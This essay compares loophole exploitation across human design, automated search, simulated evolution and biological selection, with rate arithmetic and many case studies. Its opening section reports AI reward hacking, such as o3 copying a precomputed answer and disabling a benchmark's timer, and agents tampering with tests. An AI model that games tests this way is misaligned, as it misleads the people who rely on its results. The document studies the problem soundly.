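# How often people, evolution and automated search exploit loopholes in design tasks

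## What counts as a loophole, and how rates can be compared

A parent tells a child to get the toys off the bedroom floor, and the child piles them on the bed. The floor is clear, as the parent asked, but the room is as untidy as before. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found this kind of behaviour prevalent, frequent and varied in daily life.

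The same thing happens in engineering and software, wherever one party produces a solution and something else scores it. A loophole exploit is a solution that satisfies a test as written but defeats its purpose. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring, such as a suite of software tests, a physics simulator, a laboratory cycle for measuring car exhaust, a racing rule book or a human judge (in the example above, the parent looking at the floor). The exploit rate is the share of solutions that are loophole exploits, and it means little unless one knows which solutions are in the denominator. AI researchers usually call this behavior "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Economists know the general problem through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

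Automated search here means any program that generates many candidate solutions and keeps the ones the evaluator scores well. It has a much stronger reputation for finding loopholes than human engineers do. That reputation may be fair, but nobody seems to have measured people, living things under selection and automated search on the same scale, and the existing figures are counts of different things.

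### Four things that often go by one name

Cheating is deliberate when the cheater understands the purpose of a test and goes around it anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case that seems to fit. METR, a group that tests AI models, set OpenAI's o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The routine searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that instead of computing its own. It also disabled the scorer's timing mechanism. When METR asked ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was in line with what the user wanted, and METR allows that a model may treat such tasks as a game in which odd solutions are part of the challenge.

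Unintended exploitation has the same result, but the exploiter doesn't understand what the test is for. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, and so may hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Exploitation by simulated evolution or natural selection is always unintended, since neither process understands a test's purpose.

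A plain error is an honest attempt that fails in a way nobody checked for. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show a program that had to return the positive numbers from a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Such errors can outnumber exploits. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen AI models 26 long engineering tasks, with eight tries at each. Eight of these were software tasks. One in seven software attempts, or about 128, passed every check on the cases the model could see but scored zero on held-out tests, which were unavailable while the solution was being written. Across the entire benchmark, Cole and colleagues counted 38 exploit attempts.

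An exploit and an undetected error look the same in the results, because both pass the check but fail the purpose. With a person or a language model, one can at least read the record of what came before. A blind search leaves no such record, because only the score guides it. Any search result that passes but fails the purpose is therefore counted as an exploit, including some that would count as ordinary bugs if a programmer had written them. This probably inflates the figures for search somewhat, and there is no clean way to correct for it.

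A surprising solution that works as intended is not an exploit. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line of the board against the champion Lee Sedol, although players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was its purpose. Strangeness is therefore poor evidence of a loophole, and a count of "unexpected results" mixes exploits with discoveries.

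Researchers also differ on whether to count acts or outcomes. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an AI agent (a language model that can act on a computer) as hacking if it tampers with the tests, even when its answer is correct. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) counts both: a response that defines its own tests is an attempt, and it is a "strict hack" only if the solution is also wrong. For one model in that study, the attempt rate stayed between 90% and 99% on easy and hard problems alike, while the strict hacking rate rose by about 30 percentage points from the easiest third of problems to the hardest because the model failed more of the hard problems. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) cautions that an unearned pass does not always establish reward hacking, since a badly specified task or a misaligned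 checker can produce one.

Under the definition above, a loophole exploit must pass the evaluator but fail the task's purpose. If the evaluator rejects it, it counts only as an attempt.

### Why raw counts mislead

Much of what people know about loopholes in simulated evolution comes from anecdotes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues put out a call on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes from them for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Nobody counted the experiments behind those submissions, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. It is also unclear whether such anecdotes overstate or understate how common exploits are. Runs in which nothing odd happened don't become anecdotes, which makes exploits look more common than they are. But researchers who find an exploit tend to fix the bug and refocus the experiment, as Lehman and colleagues point out, and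 the published paper then doesn't mention it.

Records of human exploits are biased in a different way, because people who exploit a test have good reason to hide it. The cases that become public are mainly the ones that a regulator, a race official or a rival caught. Comparing people with AI models is difficult even when both are observed. METR pays people to do the same tasks as its AI models, with a bonus for high scores, and knows of only one person who exploited a task in the way the models do. It adds that people can also use cruder methods, such as starting the clock late, and that in rare cases they do.

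The count also depends on how thoroughly researchers look for exploits. METR first inspected runs with implausibly high scores. In the three task families where it found exploits this way, it then read every run and found far more exploit attempts, because many had failed and so had not produced high scores.

Then there is the denominator. *SWE-Marathon* is a benchmark of 20 software tasks, each of which would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The figures in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) run from zero to 15% depending on what one divides by what:

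| Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one exploit-like action | 1,300 runs | 13.8% |
| Runs that submitted a bypass of the checks | 1,300 runs | 10.2% |
| Runs that earned a reward through a bypass | 1,300 runs | 0% |
| Failures that reviewers put down to exploitation | 526 failures, from a subset of tasks | 15.4% |

Any of these figures would be accurate in a headline. The first two are also lower bounds, because an auditor would find no evidence in a program that was subtly fitted to the visible tests.

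The figures also change when exploits are counted per task instead of per run. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs across one large set of tasks and in every run on one task from another set, so neither figure can be treated as o3's overall exploit rate. In Cole and colleagues, the average was 38 attempts in 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. A model that made attempts at that rate, independently each time, would make at least one on about 10% of the tasks it tried eight times. Real attempts cluster, however. Gemini 4 Argon, the model with the highest rate, made seven of its eleven attempts on one task. Some researchers deliberately use a larger unit than the run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports its rate per series of consecutive games, on the grounds that hacking often emerges only after an agent has played some games.

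Changing the denominator can even reverse a ranking. Two papers analysed the same released set of AI-written programs. Stroebl and colleagues took the programs that passed a benchmark's original, rather thin tests and calculated what share failed a fuller set. This share was higher for weaker models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, took the wrong programs and calculated what share passed the thin tests. This share was higher for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results are correct. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, and those it does write are presumably closer to right. Most of these programs are ordinary errors rather than exploits, but the same arithmetic applies to exploits.

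Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*. They say a defensible report of exploit rates should state the unit of analysis, what opportunity there was to inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging what is an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists when somebody closes the loophole. They decline to infer any general effect of model size from rates that studies measured in different ways.

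### A small model

Some arithmetic shows how far these choices can carry a comparison. Take a single candidate solution. Let *e* be the chance that it is an exploit that passes the evaluator, and *c* the chance that it is correct and passes. Everything else fails. After the evaluator comes inspection, meaning any check of a solution beyond the score that selected it. Let *d* be the chance that inspection rejects an exploit, and assume for simplicity that it never rejects a correct solution. The exploit share of accepted solutions is then

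*e*(1 − *d*) / (*e*(1 − *d*) + *c*)

The inputs in this table are invented, to show the behaviour of the formula. They estimate nothing.

| | *e* | *c* | Exploit share, no inspection | Exploit share, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 91% |
| Person | 0.03 | 0.30 | 9% | 1% |

The person in this example exploits loopholes 300 times as often per attempt as the search does, but without inspection, the share of accepted solutions that are exploits is about eleven times as high for the search. That share depends only on *d* and the ratio of *e* to *c*. The search produces 100 exploits for every correct solution, and the person produces one for every ten. Inspection that catches nine exploits in ten divides both ratios by ten, which lowers the person's share from 9% to about 1% but the search's only from 99% to 91%. Inspectors would have to catch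 999 exploits in every 1,000 to bring the search's share down to the 9% that the person reaches without inspection.

In this model, the number of scandals depends on how strict inspectors are as well as on how often people exploit loopholes, so it is a poor measure of people's behavior. Suppose people submit 1,000 solutions with *e* = 0.03, so that 30 are exploits. Inspectors who catch one in ten exploits will expose 3 and let 27 through, while inspectors who catch nine in ten will expose 27 and let 3 through. Even though people behaved the same way in both cases, the stricter inspection produces nine times as many known exploits and leaves a ninth as many undetected.

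The chance of finding at least one exploit also depends on the number of candidates tried. For *N* independent tries, it is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*. For the blind search, where *e* is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 0.1% for 10 tries and over 99.9% for 100,000. The chance that those 100,000 tries include at least one correct solution is about 10%.

Whether a large *N* raises the exploit share depends on how the process picks its winner. If it picks at random from the passing candidates, more tries don't change that share. Iyengar proves this for AI models whose answers go through an imperfect checker. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. Extra tries raise the chance of acceptance but don't affect the share that are correct.

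Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can favor exploits, because they often outscore honest work. For example, a program that copies the answer can appear to run almost infinitely fast, which no honest program can match. Take the invented person again, with *e* = 0.03, but suppose that we collect 100 such candidates and that any exploit among them beats every honest entry. An exploit now wins about 95% of the time, up from 9% when the choice among passing candidates was random. That assumption is extreme. In the benchmark of Cole and colleagues, only 8 of the 38 exploit attempts earned any reward, and most of those earned little. Iyengar finds that choosing the top score can help or hurt even when the errors are ordinary mistakes. The result depends on how many of the very highest scores belong to correct solutions. On one set of mathematics problems, choosing the top score gave correct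 answers 86 to 93% of the time, against about 81% for a panel of AI judges that accepted or rejected each answer. On a set of hard science questions, it gave correct answers about 43% of the time, which was worse than asking a single judge.

The formula for *N* tries assumes that every problem is equally vulnerable, which is never true. In Iyengar's example, which concerns correct answers rather than exploits, a small language model succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of mathematics problems. By the formula, it should solve 96% of the problems within ten tries, but it solves only 61%, because it almost never solves about a third of them. An average exploit rate will mislead in the same way if a few easily exploited evaluators account for most of the exploits. Uneven difficulty can make the exploit share rise with *N* after all. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs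 among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks are solved within a few tries and the hard ones that remain produce more false passes.

### Three explanations for the difference

Suppose automated search produces more exploits per accepted solution than people do. One explanation is search strength: how many candidates a process tries, how varied they are, and how strongly it favours high scores. If this is the main cause, a search that stops after a handful of candidates should rarely produce exploits, and the exploit share should rise as the search runs longer or selects harder for the top score. A contest with thousands of human entrants and a prize for the best score is also a strong search, so it should produce exploits much as a program does.

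Another explanation is human priors, the knowledge and habits that lead people to consider some solutions and never think of others. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, does not start with random arrangements of steel. The model represents these priors as a low ratio of *e* to *c*. If this explanation is right, the gap between people and programs should remain when both get the same evaluator, the same number of tries and no inspection, but shrink when a search starts from human-made examples. Language models should also behave more like people than a blind search does, because they learn from human writing, at least until further training for high scores makes them less similar.

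The remaining possible explanation for the difference is inspection. Colleagues, customers and officials who know what the work is for usually check what people produce, whereas a program's output may only be scored. If inspection explains the difference, people and programs should produce exploits and correct solutions in similar proportions before anyone inspects them, and equal inspection should close the gap. Human exploits should also be common wherever nobody checks anything but the score.

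These explanations can all be partly true, and each could matter most in a different field. The usual comparison is between a program's best-scoring result out of thousands, which nobody has inspected, and one design by an engineer whose colleagues have reviewed it. All three factors differ between the two, so to separate their effects, a study has to vary one factor while holding the other two constant.

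## Simulated evolution and evolved circuits

Simulated evolution resembles the blind search in the model above more closely than the other methods compared here do. A run can test hundreds of thousands of candidates, selecting them only by score, and often nobody looks at any of them until the end.

### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a common form of simulated evolution. The programmer chooses a way to write every possible candidate as a string of symbols, often ones and zeros, and a fitness function, which gives each candidate a score. The fitness function is the evaluator. The program then works in a loop:

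1. It creates a population of candidates, usually at random.
2. It tests every candidate and records its fitness score.
3. It selects parents for the next generation, favoring those with high scores.
4. It recombines pairs of parents, for example by joining the first part of one string to the last part of another.
5. It mutates the offspring by changing a few symbols at random.
6. It goes back to step 2 with the new generation, and stops after a set number of rounds or when the scores are good enough.

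Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure a corner of a reconfigurable chip. Each generation had 50 candidates, each a string of 1,800 bits. The program copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. It picked parents for the other 49 by rank, so that the top string would have on average twice as many offspring as one in the middle. The chance of recombination was 70%, and mutation changed an average of 2.7 bits per string. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, and at five seconds per test it took two to three weeks.

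About 10^542 different strings of that length exist, so the run tested only a tiny fraction of them. It could still succeed because good candidates pass on most of their bits, and small improvements accumulate. Loopholes spread in the same way, because once a candidate gets a top score by exploiting the fitness function, its offspring mostly inherit the trick, which can then take over the population. The earlier formula for *N* independent tries therefore fits a genetic algorithm badly, and the share of exploits among all its candidates is a poor measure of how often it finds one. It is fairer to count runs, since each run either ends in an exploit or doesn't.

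### Loopholes that researchers found

The most quoted case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues comes from work on repairing faulty programs by genetic search. The fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs with perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers read these programs and found that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the stored files when it ran, and because the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, the other programs then got perfect scores too. Counting each candidate separately would give many exploits, although only one program had deleted the files. In this and similar cases, researchers eventually got working programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions.

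Fixing one loophole sometimes opened another. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, that could jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most of the evolved creatures jumped, but occasionally one was a tall tower that scored well by standing still. To prevent this, he instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994, when he rewarded creatures for average speed over ten simulated seconds and got tall, rigid ones that fell over. He fixed it by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

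Those creatures obeyed the simulated physics, but others exploited errors in it. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved time by calculating the motion of small bodies in coarser time steps. The robots shrank to a few cells, which made the steps so coarse that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program registered a collision and pushed them back out with a strong upward force. That push gave the robots free energy, which let them vibrate quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its steps. Lehman and colleagues don't say how anyone first noticed the exploit.

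Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs, known as digital organisms, and wanted to stop them from copying themselves any faster so that he could study another trait. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. He switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism as soon as it copied faster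 than its ancestors.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

The carbon case suggests how much an evaluator can depend on the people who normally use it. No physicist would propose stacking all the atoms on one spot, so nobody had needed the model to rule it out. Marc Schoenauer also ran into this problem in geophysics, when he evolved maps of underground rock layers that got excellent scores on a standard criterion in the field. An expert said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could take the maps for a solution. Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often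 leave out what experts know implicitly. These cases are good evidence that human priors hide loopholes, but they don't show how many exploits those priors prevent.

The Atari game Q\*bert allows a rough comparison between people and a search program, because both tried to raise the same score. A team at the University of Freiburg applied an evolutionary algorithm to the game, and it exploited two bugs, one of which people already knew about. The other let the player pile up points without leaving the first level, and it raised the state-of-the-art score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known of this bug after decades of play. This suggests that people missed it more because of their prior assumptions than because they made too few attempts, though some players may have encountered it without reporting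 it.

A search guided by a language model can still exploit loopholes, even though the model has learned from human writing, which should help if human priors are protective. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes such a search for solar-panel structures. The first runs got extremely high scores with structures whose upper tiers floated unattached, and with others that exploited the coarse steps of the optics simulator. The researchers repeatedly ran the search, inspected the results with the help of a coding agent, and patched the scoring function or the simulator.

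### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

Thompson's experiment is harder to classify. It used 100 of the small cells on a chip, each able to perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its neighbors. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none, and many people thought the task couldn't be done without one. Each cell responds within five billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second.

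Each test played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst, giving a reading *i*. The score was:

fitness = 1/10 × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* for the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* for the 10 kHz bursts) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so it didn't matter which tone gave the high voltage. Thompson adjusted the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ in advance to close a loophole. With both set to 1, small quirks in the measurement gave scores slightly above zero to useless circuits that passed their input straight through to the output, and the search got stuck on them. With the adjusted constants, such circuits scored zero.

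The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant five volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input. The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

To learn how the final circuit worked, Thompson froze cells at constant values and kept each one frozen if performance didn't drop. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of those had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them severely reduced performance, although its output led nowhere. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which an engineer designing with logic gates would normally ignore.

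A circuit like that may fail when its surroundings change. During the run, the chip's temperature had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, it lost about 7% of its score. But another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit was therefore less fragile than Lehman and colleagues suggest when they write that it worked only in the temperature conditions of the lab.

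Whether the circuit exploited a loophole depends on its purpose. Thompson wanted to see what a search could do if it was free to use all the physics of the chip, and for that purpose the circuit was a success. Lehman and colleagues also class it as a legitimate solution in their collection. A manufacturer who wanted a design to load onto thousands of chips would have judged it differently, since a perfect score on one chip at one temperature is weak evidence that the design will work on other chips or at other temperatures. Thompson proposed to address this by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

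### Strange results that worked

Babak Hodjat was trying out a computing platform called EC-star on a standard problem in which a program has to pick out the right input signal and forward it. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to do this correctly, so Hodjat suspected an exploit. His team expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation and tested a solution on every possible case. It passed them all, which left no input on which it could fail. Its code showed that it used the order in which the platform evaluated rules to do part of the task. The solution therefore depended on an unstated feature of its platform, much as Thompson's circuit depended on its chip, and would presumably fail on a platform that evaluated rules in another order.

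NASA evolved an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip for its Space Technology 5 mission, which involved three small satellites. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) describe using two evolutionary algorithms that represented the antenna in different ways. They built and tested the best design from each, and both outperformed an antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The planned orbit then changed, which changed the antenna requirements. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden report that the team mostly just changed the fitness functions, and designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month. One of these flew in March 2006 and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

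Engineers built and measured the antenna, whereas the falling creatures existed only in simulation. An antenna design that worked only because of a simulator error would therefore have failed on the test bench.

### Why there is still no exploit rate

Lehman and colleagues describe their 32 anecdotes about surprises in digital evolution as a "greatest hits" collection. Only 11 of its 27 headings are in the two categories about loopholes, which cover badly chosen fitness functions and exploited bugs. The other 16 concern solutions that were better than expected or that resembled something in biology. Lehman and colleagues judge that selecting for something other than what one intended is "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises researchers. This compares kinds of surprise but doesn't estimate how many runs contain one. They suggest surveying researchers about how often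 they are surprised, but that would measure people's expectations rather than the exploit rate.

The sequel by Dharna and colleagues, from August 2026, has the same limits. It contains 26 accounts from many branches of machine learning. Sixteen are new, firsthand accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public descriptions. The collection concentrates on behavior that surprised researchers who were studying something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether an AI system will manipulate or coerce people. That makes the cases more natural, but as with the older anecdotes, nobody counted the projects they were drawn from.

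Some newer accounts are more useful for explaining exploits than for counting them. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent instead stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. This made the game's hero hallucinate, so that nearby monsters changed appearance at random. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code recorded a success. With this trick, the agent appeared to succeed 40% of the time. Earlier algorithms tested on this task had never found it. Klissarov and colleagues had used a language model's assessments of progress to reward exploration, and they speculated that this strengthened the search, so that it reached rarer parts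 of the game. If they are right, a strong search may exploit an evaluator even if weaker searches have not.

Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate people playing Minecraft, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining certain items. The agent could close a menu at the right moment to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. Another agent, which had started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably craft basic tools, didn't exploit this bug. The reward was the same for both, so the difference probably came from what each had learned from people. The researchers guess that the second agent had a stronger habit of crafting things properly. This suggests that a firm habit in the task at hand protects against such exploits better than broad exposure to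 human behavior, although this is one comparison in one game.

Measuring an exploit rate requires repeating the same search many times and checking how each run ended. Studies that do this tend to count something else. *Evolving controllers for simulated car racing* reports several runs of 100 generations each. Most produced a best score of about 3, and at least one produced a score above 6. The driver with the highest score had steered into the box in the middle of the track, where it could get close enough to some of the target points to score without going around the wall. The other drivers also failed to get around the track properly, but they did not exploit the scoring. Someone who kept only the top scorer would have kept the exploit and missed that it was one of several failures.

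Feldt (1998) evolved 80 programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft and tested them on 10,000 cases, but he measured how often they failed, not how often they exploited loopholes. According to Lehman and colleagues, his braking simulations also contained a loophole. A large enough force overflowed the computer's number format and could register as zero, so a program that would have torn the aircraft apart got a perfect score for gentle braking. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many programs exploited the error.

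*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) comes closest to giving a rate of loophole exploitation. Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally set its timing. At first he rewarded only proper oscillation, and the search could not get started, so he also rewarded any output signal, even noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and unsteady. These circuits were working as radios, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial and the transistors amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory.

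Bird and Layzell don't say how many of these radios there were. If all of them came from the ten runs that failed to produce an oscillator, and the ten successes were real, the exploit rate was at most 50% of runs. But replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and some evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. If the purpose was a design that other people could build, those circuits also passed the test without achieving the purpose.

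## Natural selection and selective breeding

Bird and Layzell could check whether their circuits did what they had wanted, but natural selection has no intended result to check against. Organisms that leave more offspring pass on more of their traits. Nobody chose the number of offspring as a stand-in for some other goal, so there is no loophole to exploit.

A cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, such as reed warblers, and the warblers raise its chicks. The cuckoo exploits the warbler's habit of feeding whatever chick is in its nest, which presumably spread because it usually kept warbler chicks alive. Keeping them alive is the habit's function, and that function can take the place of an intended purpose. The cuckoo doesn't exploit a loophole in natural selection itself, because it does leave offspring. In biology, then, "loophole" makes sense relative to the function of a living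 system or a criterion that a breeder has set. Biologists call many exploiters "cheats" or "selfish genes" to describe their effects, not their motives.

### Breeding from the best hen or the best cage

In selective breeding, a person chooses which animals become parents, while mutation and recombination produce the candidates. The breeder's prior beliefs shape the selection criteria but do little to limit which candidates appear.

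Egg farms often keep several hens in one cage, where they may injure or kill each other by pecking. A breeder who wants productive flocks could simply breed from the hens that lay the most eggs. But a hen can also come out on top by keeping her cage-mates from the food. Geneticists handle this by giving each bird a direct effect *D* on its own output and a social effect *S* on the output of each cage-mate. In a cage of *n* birds:

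output of one bird = its own *D* + the sum of its cage-mates' *S*

effect of one bird on the whole cage = *D* + (*n* − 1)*S*

Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 8 more eggs a year but makes each of her cage-mates lay 2 fewer (the numbers are invented). In a cage of nine with one carrier, the carrier lays 8 more eggs and the other hens lay 16 fewer in total. Breeding from the top hen in each cage spreads the gene. Once all nine hens carry it, each gains 8 eggs and loses 16, so each lays 8 fewer than if none carried it. Breeding from the cages that lay the most eggs selects against the gene.

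*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982. Each cage held a family of hens with the same father, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% in an unselected control line whose hens lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because hens survived about twice as long within the year. Their daily rate of laying rose by less than a third.

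Muir's report compares the group-selected hens with an unselected control. A popular version of the story, told for example by Prosocial World (2016), adds a line that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and ends with a cage of nine in which six hens have been killed by the others. Muir's report has no comparison with such a line. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, Muir describes another comparison, between 12 group-selected hens and 12 commercial ones, all with untrimmed beaks. After about 30 weeks, mortality was 4% for Muir's birds and 40% for the commercial ones. One death among 12 birds would be 8%, so the percentages are either imprecise or based on more birds. The commercial hens presumably also differed from Muir's in more than how breeders had selected them.

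*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a more direct test in Japanese quail. Researchers selected two lines for weight at six weeks while limiting the birds' access to food. They chose parents in one line only for direct effects and in the other for an index that included social effects. After 23 rounds of selection, the line selected on the index had gained about half a gram per round. The other line had gained no weight, and its mortality had risen. This fully qualifies as a loophole exploit because the line's direct effects had improved, as the criterion required, while its social effects had worsened and cancelled the gain.

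Breeders have since changed what they measure. *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens* (2026) describes a commercial line bred for survival and behavior as well as eggs, as most commercial laying lines now are. Most of the line's hens live in group cages when the breeders first select among them.

### Enzymes that fit the test

Directed evolution applies the same method to molecules. Chemists make many mutated versions of an enzyme, test them, and mutate the best ones again. The first demonstration came in 1993, when Chen and Arnold tested only about 4,000 variants, according to *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* (2026). A well-known maxim in the field is that you get what you screen for, and early tests often relied on something easy to see, such as a color change or a clear ring around a bacterial colony.

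Most projects measure an enzyme's activity on a single model substrate (a chemical the enzyme acts on), even when chemists want an enzyme that works on many. *Promiscuity‐Guided Enzyme Evolution via Substrate Multiplexed Screening* (2026) points to lineages in which intermediate variants worked better on other useful substrates than the final variant did. If the goal was a versatile enzyme, the search moved past better variants while the measured activity kept rising. Nobody knows how often this happens, because chemists notice it only when they retest earlier variants on a range of substrates.

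### A gene that biases inheritance

Animals usually carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and put one into each sperm or egg. Each copy normally has a 50% chance of reaching a given offspring. With those odds, a gene can spread only by helping its carriers survive and reproduce, or by luck. *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* (Zanders and Malik, 2015) quotes the geneticist James Crow, who admired this system as a fair test of genes but called it "vulnerable at many points". A meiotic driver is a gene, or a group of linked genes, that gets into more than half of the working sperm or eggs, so it can spread even while it harms its carriers.

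The best-known driver is the *t* haplotype, a large block of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit as a unit. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* explains how it works in a male with one *t* chromosome and one normal one. He produces equal numbers of both kinds of sperm. Several genes in the block act together as a poison that impairs swimming, and another acts as an antidote that protects the sperm carrying *t*. The normal sperm move vigorously but make little progress, so the *t* sperm are more likely to reach the egg. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) reports that about 90% of the male's offspring inherit *t*. Females pass it on at the normal rate of 50%.

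Most variants of *t* kill embryos that carry two copies. When both parents are carriers, about 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the embryos should die. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports a 40% reduction in litter size, from seven pups to four.

If mice mate at random and these deaths are the only cost, one can work out how common *t* should become. Let *d* be the share of a carrier male's offspring that inherit it. The share of carriers in the population then settles at

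1 − √((1 − *d*) / *d*)

If inheritance is fair (*d* = 0.5), *t* dies out. If *d* is 0.9, two-thirds of mice should carry it, but the actual share is far lower. Carroll, Meagher and colleagues (2004), in *Fitness effects of a selfish gene (the Mus t complex)*, cite one survey that found *t* in 6.2% of 3,263 mice from three continents and another that found it in 12% of 1,068 Danish mice.

### What holds the gene back

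Cheney's robots gained free energy from errors in their simulator, but no animal can exploit an error in the laws of physics. An exploit in nature has to work through other living things and keep working throughout an animal's life. A short test can miss the harm an exploit does. When researchers compared *t* carriers with other mice in cages and staged encounters, the results were mixed, and carrier males tended to dominate in a small arena. Carroll and colleagues released 234 mice into ten large enclosures, where they competed for territory and mates for about ten months. Carrier males were less able to hold territories. Among the nearly 2,000 offspring, *t* was 48.5% less common than expected from its biased transmission, and 34.3% less common than expected from fair inheritance.

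Competition between males' sperm may be an even larger obstacle to *t*. Manser and colleagues followed a population of wild mice in which almost half of 682 litters had more than one father. In earlier laboratory trials, carrier males that competed with a normal male had fathered only about 11% of the pups, since the poison disables much of a carrier's own sperm. The wild population had begun with four carriers among 12 mice, but only 11.8% of the pups born during the four and a half years of the study carried *t*. Manser and colleagues calculate that *t* should disappear if females mate with several males for more than 58% of litters, and they estimate the true figure at 61%. Given the margins of error, the two numbers are too close to make extinction certain. They also found no sign that females had evolved to mate with more males because of *t*, so this check on *t* seems to be a side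 effect of how mice mate.

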